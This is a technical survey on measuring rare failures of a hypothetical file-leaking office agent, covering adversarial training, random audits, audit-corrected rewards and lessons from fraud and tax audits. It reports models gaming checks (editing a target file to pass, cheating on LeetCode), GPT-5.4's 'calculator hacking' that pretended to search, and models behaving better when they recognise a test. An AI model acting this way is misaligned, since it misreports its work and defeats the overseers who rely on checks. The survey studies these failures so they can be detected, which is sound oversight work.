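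Training the attacker and defender together does not reliably keep attacks varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that it tended to make attacks less varied, while *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* found that attacks stayed more varied than when only the attacker trained. In work by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks when there was a single defender, and adding defenders with different weaknesses helped.

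For the office agent, the attacker should therefore get a higher reward for finding a new kind of leak than for finding another version of a known one. But all of these attackers were looking for ways to manipulate a system, and the office agent mostly leaks by accident, for instance by confusing two contacts who share a name. Learning to resist hidden instructions might not reduce these accidents at all. Only Redwood's project measured ordinary, unprovoked failures before and after training, and it found no change. The company would probably do better to restrict its attacker to realistic tasks that contain no hostile instructions.

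### How a model fails, but not how often

Suppose the attacker gets the office agent to leak in 100 of 2,000 mock tasks. That 5% rate applies only to the attacker's mailboxes. An agent that leaks once in a thousand real tasks and one that leaks once in a million could both produce it. Eshra and colleagues say that automated attacks in general show where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is.

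Search time can't be converted into a failure rate either. A filter with one glaring weakness that almost never comes up in real stories would be easy to attack but safe to use, while a filter with no obvious weakness might fail at random more often.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes three ways a system can still fail after adversarial training. Users may stumble on situations the attackers never considered, or search harder than the attackers did. A system might also behave well on purpose when it suspects it is in training.

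The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find an example. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features of a model to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time independently of the others, its probability would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for any test to measure by sampling. So far, the centre's methods have not outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

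### Correcting for too many failures

Generated cases also distort the probabilities a classifier learns from them. In Redwood's training data, 10% to 62% of snippets were injurious, depending on the source, compared with 2.4% in the ordinary test set. A filter trained on such data will predict far more failures than occur in use.

If the base rate is the only thing that has changed, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction, known as the prior-shift correction. Let t be the share of failures in the training data and p the share in real use. Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common a case like this one is among failures than among clean cases. The filter's score s and the real risk r then satisfy

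s/(1 − s) = L × t/(1 − t)

r/(1 − r) = L × p/(1 − p)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

r/(1 − r) = s/(1 − s) × [p/(1 − p)] / [t/(1 − t)]

Suppose the company trains a leak filter on equal numbers of leaks and clean tasks, so t is 0.5 and the last factor is 1. In real use, p is 1 in 10,000. If the filter scores a task at 90%, the odds of a leak are 9 × 1/9,999, so the real risk is about 1 in 1,100.

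The agent should still hand that task to a human, because the right threshold is a risk of 1 in 50,000, which corresponds to a score of about 17%. If the company forgot the correction and compared raw scores with 1 in 50,000, the agent would hand over tasks with a real risk as low as 1 in 500 million, which might be nearly all of its tasks.

The correction needs the true value of p, and the company's records show only pd, or 1 in 200,000:

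| Filter's score | Real risk of a leak | Risk calculated from recorded leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 17% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |

With the recorded rate, the agent would hand over only tasks that score above 80%. It would do every task scoring between 17% and 80% itself, although all of them are too risky.

The correction never changes the order in which a filter ranks cases. Redwood didn't need it because the team set its threshold by measuring the quality of the filtered stories. A company needs it when calculating a threshold from costs, such as the 1 in 50,000 threshold.

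It also assumes that L is the same in both settings, meaning that leaks in the training data look like real leaks and clean tasks look like real clean tasks. Adversarial cases are likely to break this assumption, since the attacker picks them because they fool the system. If every mock leak involves two contacts with the same name, the filter will learn to treat shared names as a strong sign of a leak and mostly ignore other signs, and adjusting for the base rate can't fix that. To estimate p and check L, the company needs ordinary tasks that someone has examined carefully, including those where nothing looked wrong.

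## What can random audits reveal, and how can they enter the reward?

The company can use audits, which are thorough checks of episodes picked at random, whether or not anything looked wrong. The auditor reads everything the office agent did, opens each file and message it sent, and checks whether the recipient was allowed to see it. We assume at first that auditors never make mistakes.

The company should pick which episodes to audit after the agent has finished them, so that the agent can't behave differently in the audited ones. The company also needs to know each episode's chance of selection. If a reviewer picks 2,000 suspicious-looking episodes and finds eight leaks, those eight could be all the leaks or a tiny fraction of them.

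Suppose there are N episodes and episode i has a chance qᵢ of an audit. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the company audits it and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if it contains a leak. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the failure rate is

estimate of p = (1/N) × Σ Aᵢ × hᵢ / qᵢ

A leak found in an episode with a 1% chance of an audit therefore counts as 100 leaks. Each leak contributes qᵢ × 1/qᵢ = 1 on average, so the estimate is right on average if every episode has some chance of an audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to tax audits. The factor 1/qᵢ works like an importance weight, except that the company always knows qᵢ because it sets it.

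### What 2,000 audits can find

If the company audits 2,000 of its 200,000 episodes, chosen uniformly, the sample will contain 0.2 leaks on average and has only an 18% chance of containing any. An audit that finds no leaks gives an estimated rate of zero, and one that finds a single leak gives 1 in 2,000, which is five times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many audits, but no single audit gives an estimate close to it.

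If the audits find no leaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the leak rate, which is fifteen times the true rate and thirty times the rate at which the agent breaks even. The company would need about 30,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one leak.

Audits make it possible to estimate d from the share of audited leaks that the company had already noticed, whereas the ordinary record gives only pd. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. The record would look the same if the correct responses and the accepted errors were swapped, but an audit can rule out one of the two possibilities.

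### Auditing risky tasks more often

Suppose the company knows that 2% of tasks, such as those that send files outside the company, cause 80% of leaks. In 200,000 episodes, these tasks make up 4,000 episodes and 16 of the 20 leaks, a rate of 1 in 250. If the company uses all 2,000 audits on these episodes, it finds about eight leaks.

But the company would then learn nothing about the other 98% of tasks, where a new and common kind of leak could go unnoticed. If it sets aside 300 audits for those tasks, it has a 95% chance of detecting any problem that affects 1 in 100 of them. The remaining 1,700 audits would still find about seven leaks in the risky group.

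To estimate the overall leak rate from such a split, the company calculates a rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of tasks. This is stratified sampling. If group h has a share W_h of the tasks and a leak rate p_h, the estimate has the smallest standard error when the number of audits in each group is proportional to

W_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Here it sends most of the audits to the ordinary tasks:

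| Allocation of 2,000 audits | Risky tasks | Other tasks | Leaks found, on average | Standard error, relative to the true leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to group size | 40 | 1,960 | 0.2 | 2.2 times |
| Neyman | 444 | 1,556 | 1.8 | 1.3 times |
| Mostly risky tasks | 1,700 | 300 | 6.8 | 2.6 times |
| Only risky tasks | 2,000 | 0 | 8 | No overall estimate |

The split that is best for finding leaks is therefore poor for estimating the leak rate. With only 300 audits among 196,000 ordinary tasks, each leak found there would count as about 650, so the estimate would be very noisy. Even Neyman allocation leaves an error larger than the leak rate.

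Neyman allocation also depends on the leak rate in each group, which the company doesn't know in advance. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) learn from data how to turn a model's uncertainty about each case into a probability of checking it. They restrict the search to smooth rules, because estimates can become unreliable when the uncertainty scores are noisy. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) attributes the same problem to extreme sampling probabilities.

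### Correcting the reward with audits

Audits can also correct the reward used in training:

corrected reward = proxy + (A/q) × (true − proxy)

In an unaudited episode, A is 0 and the agent gets its usual reward. In an audited one, the company multiplies any error in that reward by 1/q. Since A is 1 with probability q, the average over the random choice of audits is

proxy + q × (1/q) × (true − proxy) = true

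The variance of A is q(1 − q), so for a given episode the variance of the corrected reward is

q(1 − q) × (1/q²) × (true − proxy)² = (1 − q)/q × (true − proxy)²

Across all episodes, the variance of the corrected reward equals the variance of the true reward plus (1 − q)/q times the proxy's mean squared error.

The formula doesn't contain d, so this correction works on average even if the company misjudges d or nobody ever notices some kinds of leak. Becker's heavier penalty fails in either case. A pasted-text leak that the filter never catches still gets the right average penalty, because it has the same chance of an audit as any other episode.

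Using audits in the reward adds noise. The office agent's proxy is wrong by 20,000 in 95% of leaks, so its mean squared error is 0.95 × 20,000²/10,000, or 38,000. With an audit probability q of 1%, the added variance is 99 × 38,000, or about 3.8 million, which is a standard deviation of about 1,940. The penalty multiplied by 20 had a standard deviation of 894. An audit that finds an unnoticed leak lowers the reward by 2 million, but in 83% of training runs no audit finds one.

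At an audit rate of about 5%, or 10,000 audits, the correction is about as noisy as the heavier penalty, because each then catches about one leak in twenty. Neyman allocation reduces the added noise to about 1,090 with the same 2,000 audits, if the company notices the same share of leaks in both groups of tasks. As with other large penalties, the company has to apply the correction after any group normalisation.

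### Experiments with audits in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that this kind of noise did measurable harm. They trained two small language models on tasks with a quick check that the models had learned to cheat. In one task, Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could pass by changing the target in its own file. A stronger check could catch this. At the start, about a quarter of outputs were cheats.

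Randomly auditing 28% of the passing outputs and scaling the correction by 1/0.28 reduced cheating to below 1% in all three runs. But the share of new problems these models solved was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than for models trained with a targeted audit rule and the same budget. The shortfall was 8.0 to 11.5 points with a second random method, which audited whole groups of outputs and corrected their advantages after normalisation.

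On average, the second method makes the same update as auditing every passing output. Models trained with full audits scored within about two points of those trained with the targeted rule, so the second method's lower scores came from the randomness of the audits and how they were allocated. When Li and colleagues chose the audit probabilities to reduce variance, accuracy rose by 6.8 points in the one run they tried. On their other task, LeetCode programming problems, the second method did about as well as the targeted rule.

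Leaving out the factor 1/q gave worse results. In the LeetCode task, a cheating output scored −2.5 if an audit caught it and 3.5 otherwise. With a third of passing outputs audited, cheating scored about 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. By the end of training, 46% to 56% of outputs involved cheating.

The targeted rule audits the groups in which the fewest outputs pass, because a cheating output gains the largest advantage there. It would not help the office agent, since nearly all of its outputs pass and the groups look alike. It also gives many outputs no chance of an audit, so its results can't be used for an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

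Moya and colleagues tested a different correction on a model that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the others wrong. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of a quarter of the passing answers raised the share correct to 95.2%.

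The method pushes the model away from the errors that audits find. It first removes any part of that push that would change the overall pass rate, so a fall in accepted errors must come with a rise in correct answers. This requires a checker that never rejects correct work.

Failures were common in both studies, so the audits kept finding them. Neither study tested what happens when most audits find nothing.

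### Training a reward model on the audits

The company could instead use the audited episodes to train a reward model and score every episode with it. This avoids the factor 1/q, but 2,000 uniform audits will probably contain no leak to learn from. If the company audits only the risky tasks, the model may fail to detect leaks on other tasks.

Errors in a reward model also don't average out. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) splits the true objective into two averages over the policy's current behaviour:

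average true reward = average predicted reward + average of (true − predicted)

The predicted reward can rise during training while the true reward, which isn't measured, does not. The paper proposes periodically carrying out some of the policy's highest-rated proposals and using the results to update the reward model. This finds the reward model's mistakes that training is most likely to exploit. But highly rated proposals are not a random sample, so their results don't measure the average error across all proposals.

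The company can combine the two approaches by using the reward model's prediction as the proxy in the corrected reward. The corrected reward is then right on average no matter how inaccurate the model is, and a better model makes it less noisy. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) use a similar idea to estimate averages. They collect labels mainly where a model is uncertain and rely on its predictions elsewhere, and their confidence intervals remain valid.

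If the reward model recognises 90% of the leaks that the company would otherwise miss, the mean squared error falls from 38,000 to 3,800, which reduces the added noise by about two-thirds. But if the model also wrongly deducts 20,000 from 1 clean task in 10,000, the false alarms add 40,000 to the mean squared error, more than the model removed. The company can avoid this by auditing every episode the model flags, because q is then 1 and those episodes add no noise. The model would flag fewer than 40 episodes in 200,000.

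### When seeing the reward costs something

In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides at each step whether to accept a penalty to see its reward. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied the simplest case, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown average payoffs. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option, plus the penalties it accepts.

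When there is a fee for observing each reward, the worst-case regret over n rounds grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when observing is free. For 200,000 rounds, those are about 3,400 and 450, ignoring constants. Comparing two nearly equal options loses little reward when observing is free, since one is only slightly worse than the other, but the fee applies in full to every observation however close the options are.

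The best plan in this setting is to observe for a while and then stop for good, but it is hard to know when to stop. A rule that values one observation at a time stops too early, because a single result rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change which option the agent prefers. A company that judged audits one at a time would also stop too early, since the next audit will almost certainly find nothing. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, connect the multi-step version to planning problems in which the agent's uncertainty is part of its state.

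Stopping audits for good makes sense only if the payoffs stay the same. The office agent changes during training, so old audits go out of date. Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that, for fraud screening, past audits can't provide a guarantee about the current risk without some assumption about how that risk changes.

In a more general setting, the *monitored* decision process, a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why optimistic exploration, a common method, fails here. An optimistic agent assumes that untried actions are good until it sees that their rewards are low. In the paper's example, a corridor has a small coin nearby and a large coin farther away, and the agent sees what a coin is worth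 only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent keeps taking the nearer coin because it never sees a reward that would correct its estimate.

Parisi and colleagues' method regularly sends the agent to whatever it has tried least, regardless of reward. In their tests, it was the only method that found the best policy in most runs of every setting. Some other methods failed even when the monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random.

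In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) allow for rewards that the agent can never see. Their agent first tries to observe every reward, then assumes the worst about those it has never seen. Their upper bound on how long the agent keeps making poor choices grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, and they show that this dependence is essentially unavoidable. When the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, the agent still learned the right policy, but much more slowly. Their method beat the previous best one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five.

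These methods assume a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing. The office agent's reward breaks this assumption because an unnoticed leak earns 1. The company could fix this by treating the reward in every unaudited episode as unknown. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that the guarantees for learning a table of rewards also require some chance of seeing every reward. Uniform audits provide that chance, but with q at 1%, Kazemipour and colleagues' limit would be 100 times as large as with full visibility. Their tests also used small worlds where the agent can count its visits to every situation, which an agent that reads email cannot do.

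### When auditors miss leaks

Real auditors miss some leaks. If they catch a share s of the leaks in the episodes they check, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate averages ps, so the company has to divide it by s. It also has to use a factor of A/(qs) instead of A/q in the correction to the reward. If auditors catch 80% of leaks and find eight, the audited episodes probably contained about ten.

False alarms need a correction too. If auditors wrongly report a share f of clean episodes, the reported rate is a = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

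p = (a − f)/(s − f)

Even an f of 1 in 10,000 nearly doubles the apparent leak rate, unless a second auditor rechecks the reported leaks.

The company can estimate s, the chance that an audit catches a leak, by planting known leaks. If auditors catch 40 of 50, s is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Over that range, eight detected leaks would mean between 9 and 12 actual ones. If planted leaks are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate of s will be too high and the estimated leak rate will be too low. The company could also have experts recheck episodes that passed, as medical laboratories do with negative smears.

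El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) correct rewards in a similar way in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They estimate how often the reward is wrong in each direction and adjust for it, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on coding. Their method treats the errors as random. Neither this correction nor the heavier penalty can correct for a kind of leak that auditors never recognise. Li and colleagues warn that training would push a policy towards such blind spots.

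### OpenAI's simulated deployments

OpenAI has tried random sampling on a much larger scale, to predict how a model will behave once it is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

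The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons (92%) where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were correct in 7 (54%). The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Overall, the simulation's predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous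 model.

Realistic conversations have another advantage, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The office agent's tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased agent can't be allowed to email real people. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model generate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, another model could barely distinguish the simulated session from a real one.

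Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they could reliably detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. They assumed that their review would find any new kind that appeared ten or more times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

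The office agent's leaks are more common than that limit. In 700,000 episodes there would be about 70, but graders that recognised only 5% of them would find three or four, fewer than the threshold of ten. Comparing predictions with real use would not expose the problem, because the same graders would miss the same leaks in both. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, so a leak involving an attached file could not have been selected.

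## What has fraud detection learned about losses that nobody reports?

Banks train fraud detectors on records with the same flaw as the office agent's reward, because unreported fraud is recorded as honest payment. But banks have far more data than the office agent's company, and researchers have used it to test several of the remedies described so far. Tax authorities have a long series of random audits, which banks mostly lack.

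### How a card payment gets its label

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on one that a payments company uses every day. Security checks and simple rules reject some payments immediately. The company authorises the rest, and a classifier ranks them by risk. Investigators phone the cardholders about the riskiest payments and record whether each was genuine. When they find a fraud, they block the card and label its other recent payments too.

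Investigators have time to check only a few cards a day. Any other payment has no label until the cardholder disputes it, which may take a month. If enough time passes without a dispute, the company labels the payment genuine and adds it to the training data. When both the system and the cardholder overlook a fraud, the classifier therefore learns to treat similar payments as genuine. It learns nothing from refused payments, just as a lender learns nothing from the loans it refuses.

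### Two kinds of label, two classifiers

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways of learning from these labels on more than 75 million online card payments from 2013 to 2015, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. The larger of their two datasets had about 440 frauds a day among 185,000 payments. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late.

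The investigators' labels are recent, but they cover only payments that already looked suspicious, and far more than 0.2% of those are frauds. The late labels cover every payment but may be out of date. If one classifier learns from both kinds, the investigators' labels have little influence because the late labels far outnumber them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on each kind and averaged the two scores, so a payment reached the top of the list only if both classifiers rated it very risky.

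| Labels used in training | Defrauded cards found per 100 checks, 2013 | Defrauded cards found per 100 checks, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 |
| Both kinds, one classifier | 22 | 25 |
| Immediate labels for every payment in the past week (impossible in practice) | 25 | 30 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 32 |
| Both kinds, separate classifiers | 35 | 37 |

Separating the labels found 12 or 13 more defrauded cards a day than pooling them. It even beat a classifier that had immediate labels for every recent payment, probably because investigators label the payments ranked riskiest, and the next day's checks will also be of the payments ranked riskiest.

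The same labels are a poor guide to everything else. In the 2014–15 data, the classifier trained only on investigators' labels ranked a random fraud above a random honest payment 87% of the time. The averaged pair did so 94% of the time, and the classifier with immediate labels 96%. The office agent's company could do the same by training one leak filter on episodes that someone has reviewed and another on the many more episodes that it assumes are clean.

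Importance weighting, which should make the sample of investigated payments resemble ordinary payments, made detection worse. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues weighted each investigated payment by the average chance of selection divided by that payment's own chance. The number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checks by the classifier trained on investigators' labels fell from 32 to 26 in 2014–15 and to 25 in 2013. The system selects payments because they look fraudulent, so the payments most likely to be fraudulent got the smallest weights. Part of the drop may also come from the software, since the weighted version used a different kind of random forest (a model that averages many decision trees).

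In a control experiment, the labelled payments were a random sample of those above €500, and weighting worked as intended. Real investigators never select payments far down the ranking, so no weight can make up for their absence from the labelled data. Weighting also can't correct a steered test that never produces pasted leaks.

### Why banks rarely check payments at random

Random audits would fill that gap, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected investigators to ignore requests for them, since each random check takes the place of a more suspicious case. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of random checks using data on 12 million payments over 60 days, again with 100 checks a day. Precision was significantly lower when five of the 100 checks went to random payments than when all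 100 went to the riskiest.

That isn't surprising, because five checks a day for 60 days is 300 checks, which would find 0.6 frauds on average at a fraud rate of 0.2%. The experiment also couldn't measure the main advantage of random checks, which is that they can find fraud nobody reported. It replayed old payments, so a simulated check could only return the label already on file, and an unreported fraud would have been labeled genuine.

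Carcillo and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no checks. Each day they took 1,000 random payments that nobody had investigated, labelled them all genuine and added them to the training data. Precision rose by 5.84%, even though about two of every 1,000 payments were probably frauds. The wrong labels did little harm because investigators kept supplying correctly labelled frauds. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' tests, investigators found more than 30 defrauded cards a day.

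The office agent's company also labels unreviewed cases as clean, but it has 19 mislabelled leaks for each correctly labelled one. When failures are rare, assuming that a random case is clean is nearly always right, but it can still ruin a filter if nearly all the known failures are of one type and the mislabelled ones are of another.

### Weighting each fraud by its amount

A missed fraud of €5,000 costs more than one of €5, so a bank can use a different threshold for each payment. In the cost matrix of Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, flagging a payment costs a fixed amount c, because someone has to contact the customer whether or not the payment is honest. Missing a fraud costs the amount A. Elkan's rule then says to flag a payment when its risk is above

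c / A

If c is €10, the threshold is 1% for a €1,000 payment and 50% for a €20 payment. A payment below €10 is never worth flagging.

Höppner and colleagues also put these costs into training. If s is the classifier's score for a payment and y is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, their classifiers minimise the average of

y × (1 − s) × A + s × c

This would be the average cost if the bank flagged each payment with probability s, so it is the same sort of average that reinforcement learning optimises. Training lowers the score of an honest payment in proportion to c and raises the score of a fraud in proportion to A − c. For a fraud smaller than c, A − c is negative, so training lowers its score too and the classifier learns to let the smallest frauds through.

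They compared the new classifiers with ordinary versions, using the amount-based thresholds for all of them:

| | Two days of European card payments | Transfers at a large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 284,807 | 31,763 |
| Frauds | 492 | 506 |
| Average saving, logistic regression | €2,006 per test on half the data | €0.62 per transfer |
| Average saving, boosted decision trees | €169 per test on half the data | €3.25 per transfer |

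On the card payments, the cost-based classifiers also caught a larger share of the frauds, and a smaller share of their alerts were false alarms. On the bank's transfers, the cost-based logistic regression saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, so a bank that chose its classifier by F1 would have rejected it. F1 is a standard measure that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are right.

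Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning*, also found that giving each case its own cost, instead of one cost for each class, reduced total costs but worsened ordinary accuracy measures. However, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, in *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, found across nine datasets that using costs to make the decision generally mattered more than using them to train the classifier.

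The full loss from a fraud can be larger than the payment itself. A third of the frauds in the card data were below €1.10, and a bank that pays €10 to check each payment would ignore them all. That would be a mistake if a thief was testing a stolen card before a bigger purchase.

For the office agent, this suggests setting C separately for each file. A leaked lunch menu might cancel out the value of 200 tasks, and a leaked payroll the value of 200,000. The agent should then hand a task to a human when the risk of a leak reaches 1 in 500 for the menu or 1 in 500,000 for the payroll. The company can judge how sensitive a file is without knowing whether anyone will leak it. But amounts and sensitivities only correct C, and an unreported fraud of €5,000 still enters the training data as an honest payment.

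### Undersampling and invented frauds

Another common way to deal with rare frauds is to change the mix of training cases. Undersampling does this by discarding most of the honest ones. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained each decision tree in their random forests on all the frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen honest payments. Because they used a different sample for each of a forest's 100 trees, they lost less information than they would have with a single balanced sample.

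Undersampling can save money, at least with some classifiers. Hajek, Abedin and Sivarajah (2022) compared methods for detecting mobile-payment fraud. Random undersampling with XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, gave the largest savings, though a different method scored best on standard accuracy measures.

The scores of a classifier trained on balanced data can't be used as probabilities. Carcillo and colleagues' system relied heavily on trees trained this way. Only 0.35% of the cards it scored at about 50% were defrauded, and even among cards it scored above 99%, the share was 62%.

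A bank that compares scores with c/A needs to correct them first, but investigators who take the top 100 cards don't, because they use only the ranking. If frauds are 0.2% of payments but half of the training data, a raw score of 1% means a real risk of about 1 in 50,000 after the prior-shift correction. A bank that applied its 1% threshold for a €1,000 payment to the raw scores would therefore flag payments with almost no risk. The right cut-off for the raw score is about 83%.

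A bank can also add artificial frauds to its training data. The best-known method, SMOTE, takes a recorded fraud, finds the frauds most similar to it and creates new cases at points on the lines between it and them. This balances the classes without discarding legitimate payments, but it distorts the scores in the same way as undersampling.

The cases SMOTE invents always lie between frauds that someone has already caught, so mixing two leaks of attached files can't produce a leak of pasted text. With only one recorded leak, the office agent's company couldn't use SMOTE at all, because there would be no second leak to mix it with. An attacker that makes the agent leak in mock mailboxes can find new kinds of leak.

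### Tax audits that collect money and measure evasion

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns a year for research. It chooses them at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and examines each almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, and to train a model that scores returns by risk. Its other audits are narrower and target returns that probably understate the tax due. Because those returns aren't a random sample, the IRS doesn't use them to estimate underreporting by individuals.

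Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so the true result of every possible audit was known. Each year a selection method could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information about each. The results arrived a year late, as they often do in reality, so the first two years' choices were random. They ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

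The simplest method, greedy selection, audits the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. Epsilon-greedy picks some returns at random instead. Henderson and colleagues' own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, picks the riskier groups more often and then picks returns at random within a group. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz-Thompson formula can correct for the uneven sampling. A setting controls how strongly the method favours risky returns.

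| Method | Tax recovered | Average error of the underpayment estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, best for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

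All the methods except random selection recovered similar amounts, with overlapping confidence intervals. They differed much more in how accurately they estimated total underpayment. Greedy and epsilon-greedy rely on a model to estimate underpayment on unaudited returns, and the greedy estimate was off by 16.4% on average. Adaptive bins brought this error close to zero while recovering more than three times as much as random audits.

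An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one run. Combining the average error with the spread gives a typical miss of about 31% for the first adaptive-bins setting, 19% for greedy and 10% for epsilon-greedy. The argument for adaptive bins is that its error comes from chance, so the IRS can calculate the error's size and reduce it with more audits. The IRS could measure the greedy method's bias only by comparing its estimate with a random sample.

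The office agent's company should not expect results this good, because tax underpayment is common. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 in underpaid tax, so 600 of them would turn up about 280 cases. The same number of random audits of the office agent would find 0.06 leaks on average.

Even these audits miss some losses. The IRS adjusts its estimates for evasion that auditors have trouble finding, but Henderson and colleagues left those adjustments out. They also suggest that the audits may represent the highest incomes poorly. The results they treated as true therefore included only what careful auditors had found.

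Audits may also change how people report. Henderson and colleagues point out that an audit that finds nothing can seem unfair and make an honest taxpayer less compliant later. Their study replayed old returns, so it couldn't measure this or show whether the threat of an audit makes people more honest. The total of recovered tax excludes any such effect, which could matter more than the money the audits bring in directly.

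### How long an audit stays useful

Fraud changes, so audits become less informative about today's risk as they age. To prove that some assumption about change is unavoidable, Deng imagines two worlds in which every score, audit and label so far is identical. In one world, none of the payments the system is about to approve is fraudulent, and in the other they all are. A rule that relies only on the record has to make the same decision in both, so it can't guarantee that the current fraud rate is below 100%.

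Deng therefore has the bank state in advance how fast the risk could rise. The system may approve low-scoring payments automatically only if

upper bound on fraud in past audits + L × average age of the audits ≤ risk limit

where L is the largest expected rise per day or other period. It can block high-scoring payments automatically under a similar rule, and people review the rest.

In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments (1.28%) were frauds, which put the upper bound on the fraud rate at 1.906%. This was below the 2% limit, so the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. But the audits were 15 days old on average, and the calculation assumed that the fraud rate had not risen since then. If the bank had allowed for a rise of more than 0.006 percentage points a day, the bound would have exceeded 2%, and the system would have needed a stricter score threshold or more human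 reviews.

Deng tested the method on public data with simulated random audits:

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Automated, if risk never rises | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Cases that people still check | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Automated, if risk may rise by 1% of the limit per period | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
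| Automated, if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The automated and human-checked shares add up to more than 100% because people also audit some automated decisions. A period is a day for online payments, an hour for card payments and a longer time step for Bitcoin transactions, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The card figure also depends heavily on which payments happen to get an audit, ranging from about 33% to 96% across ten random draws.

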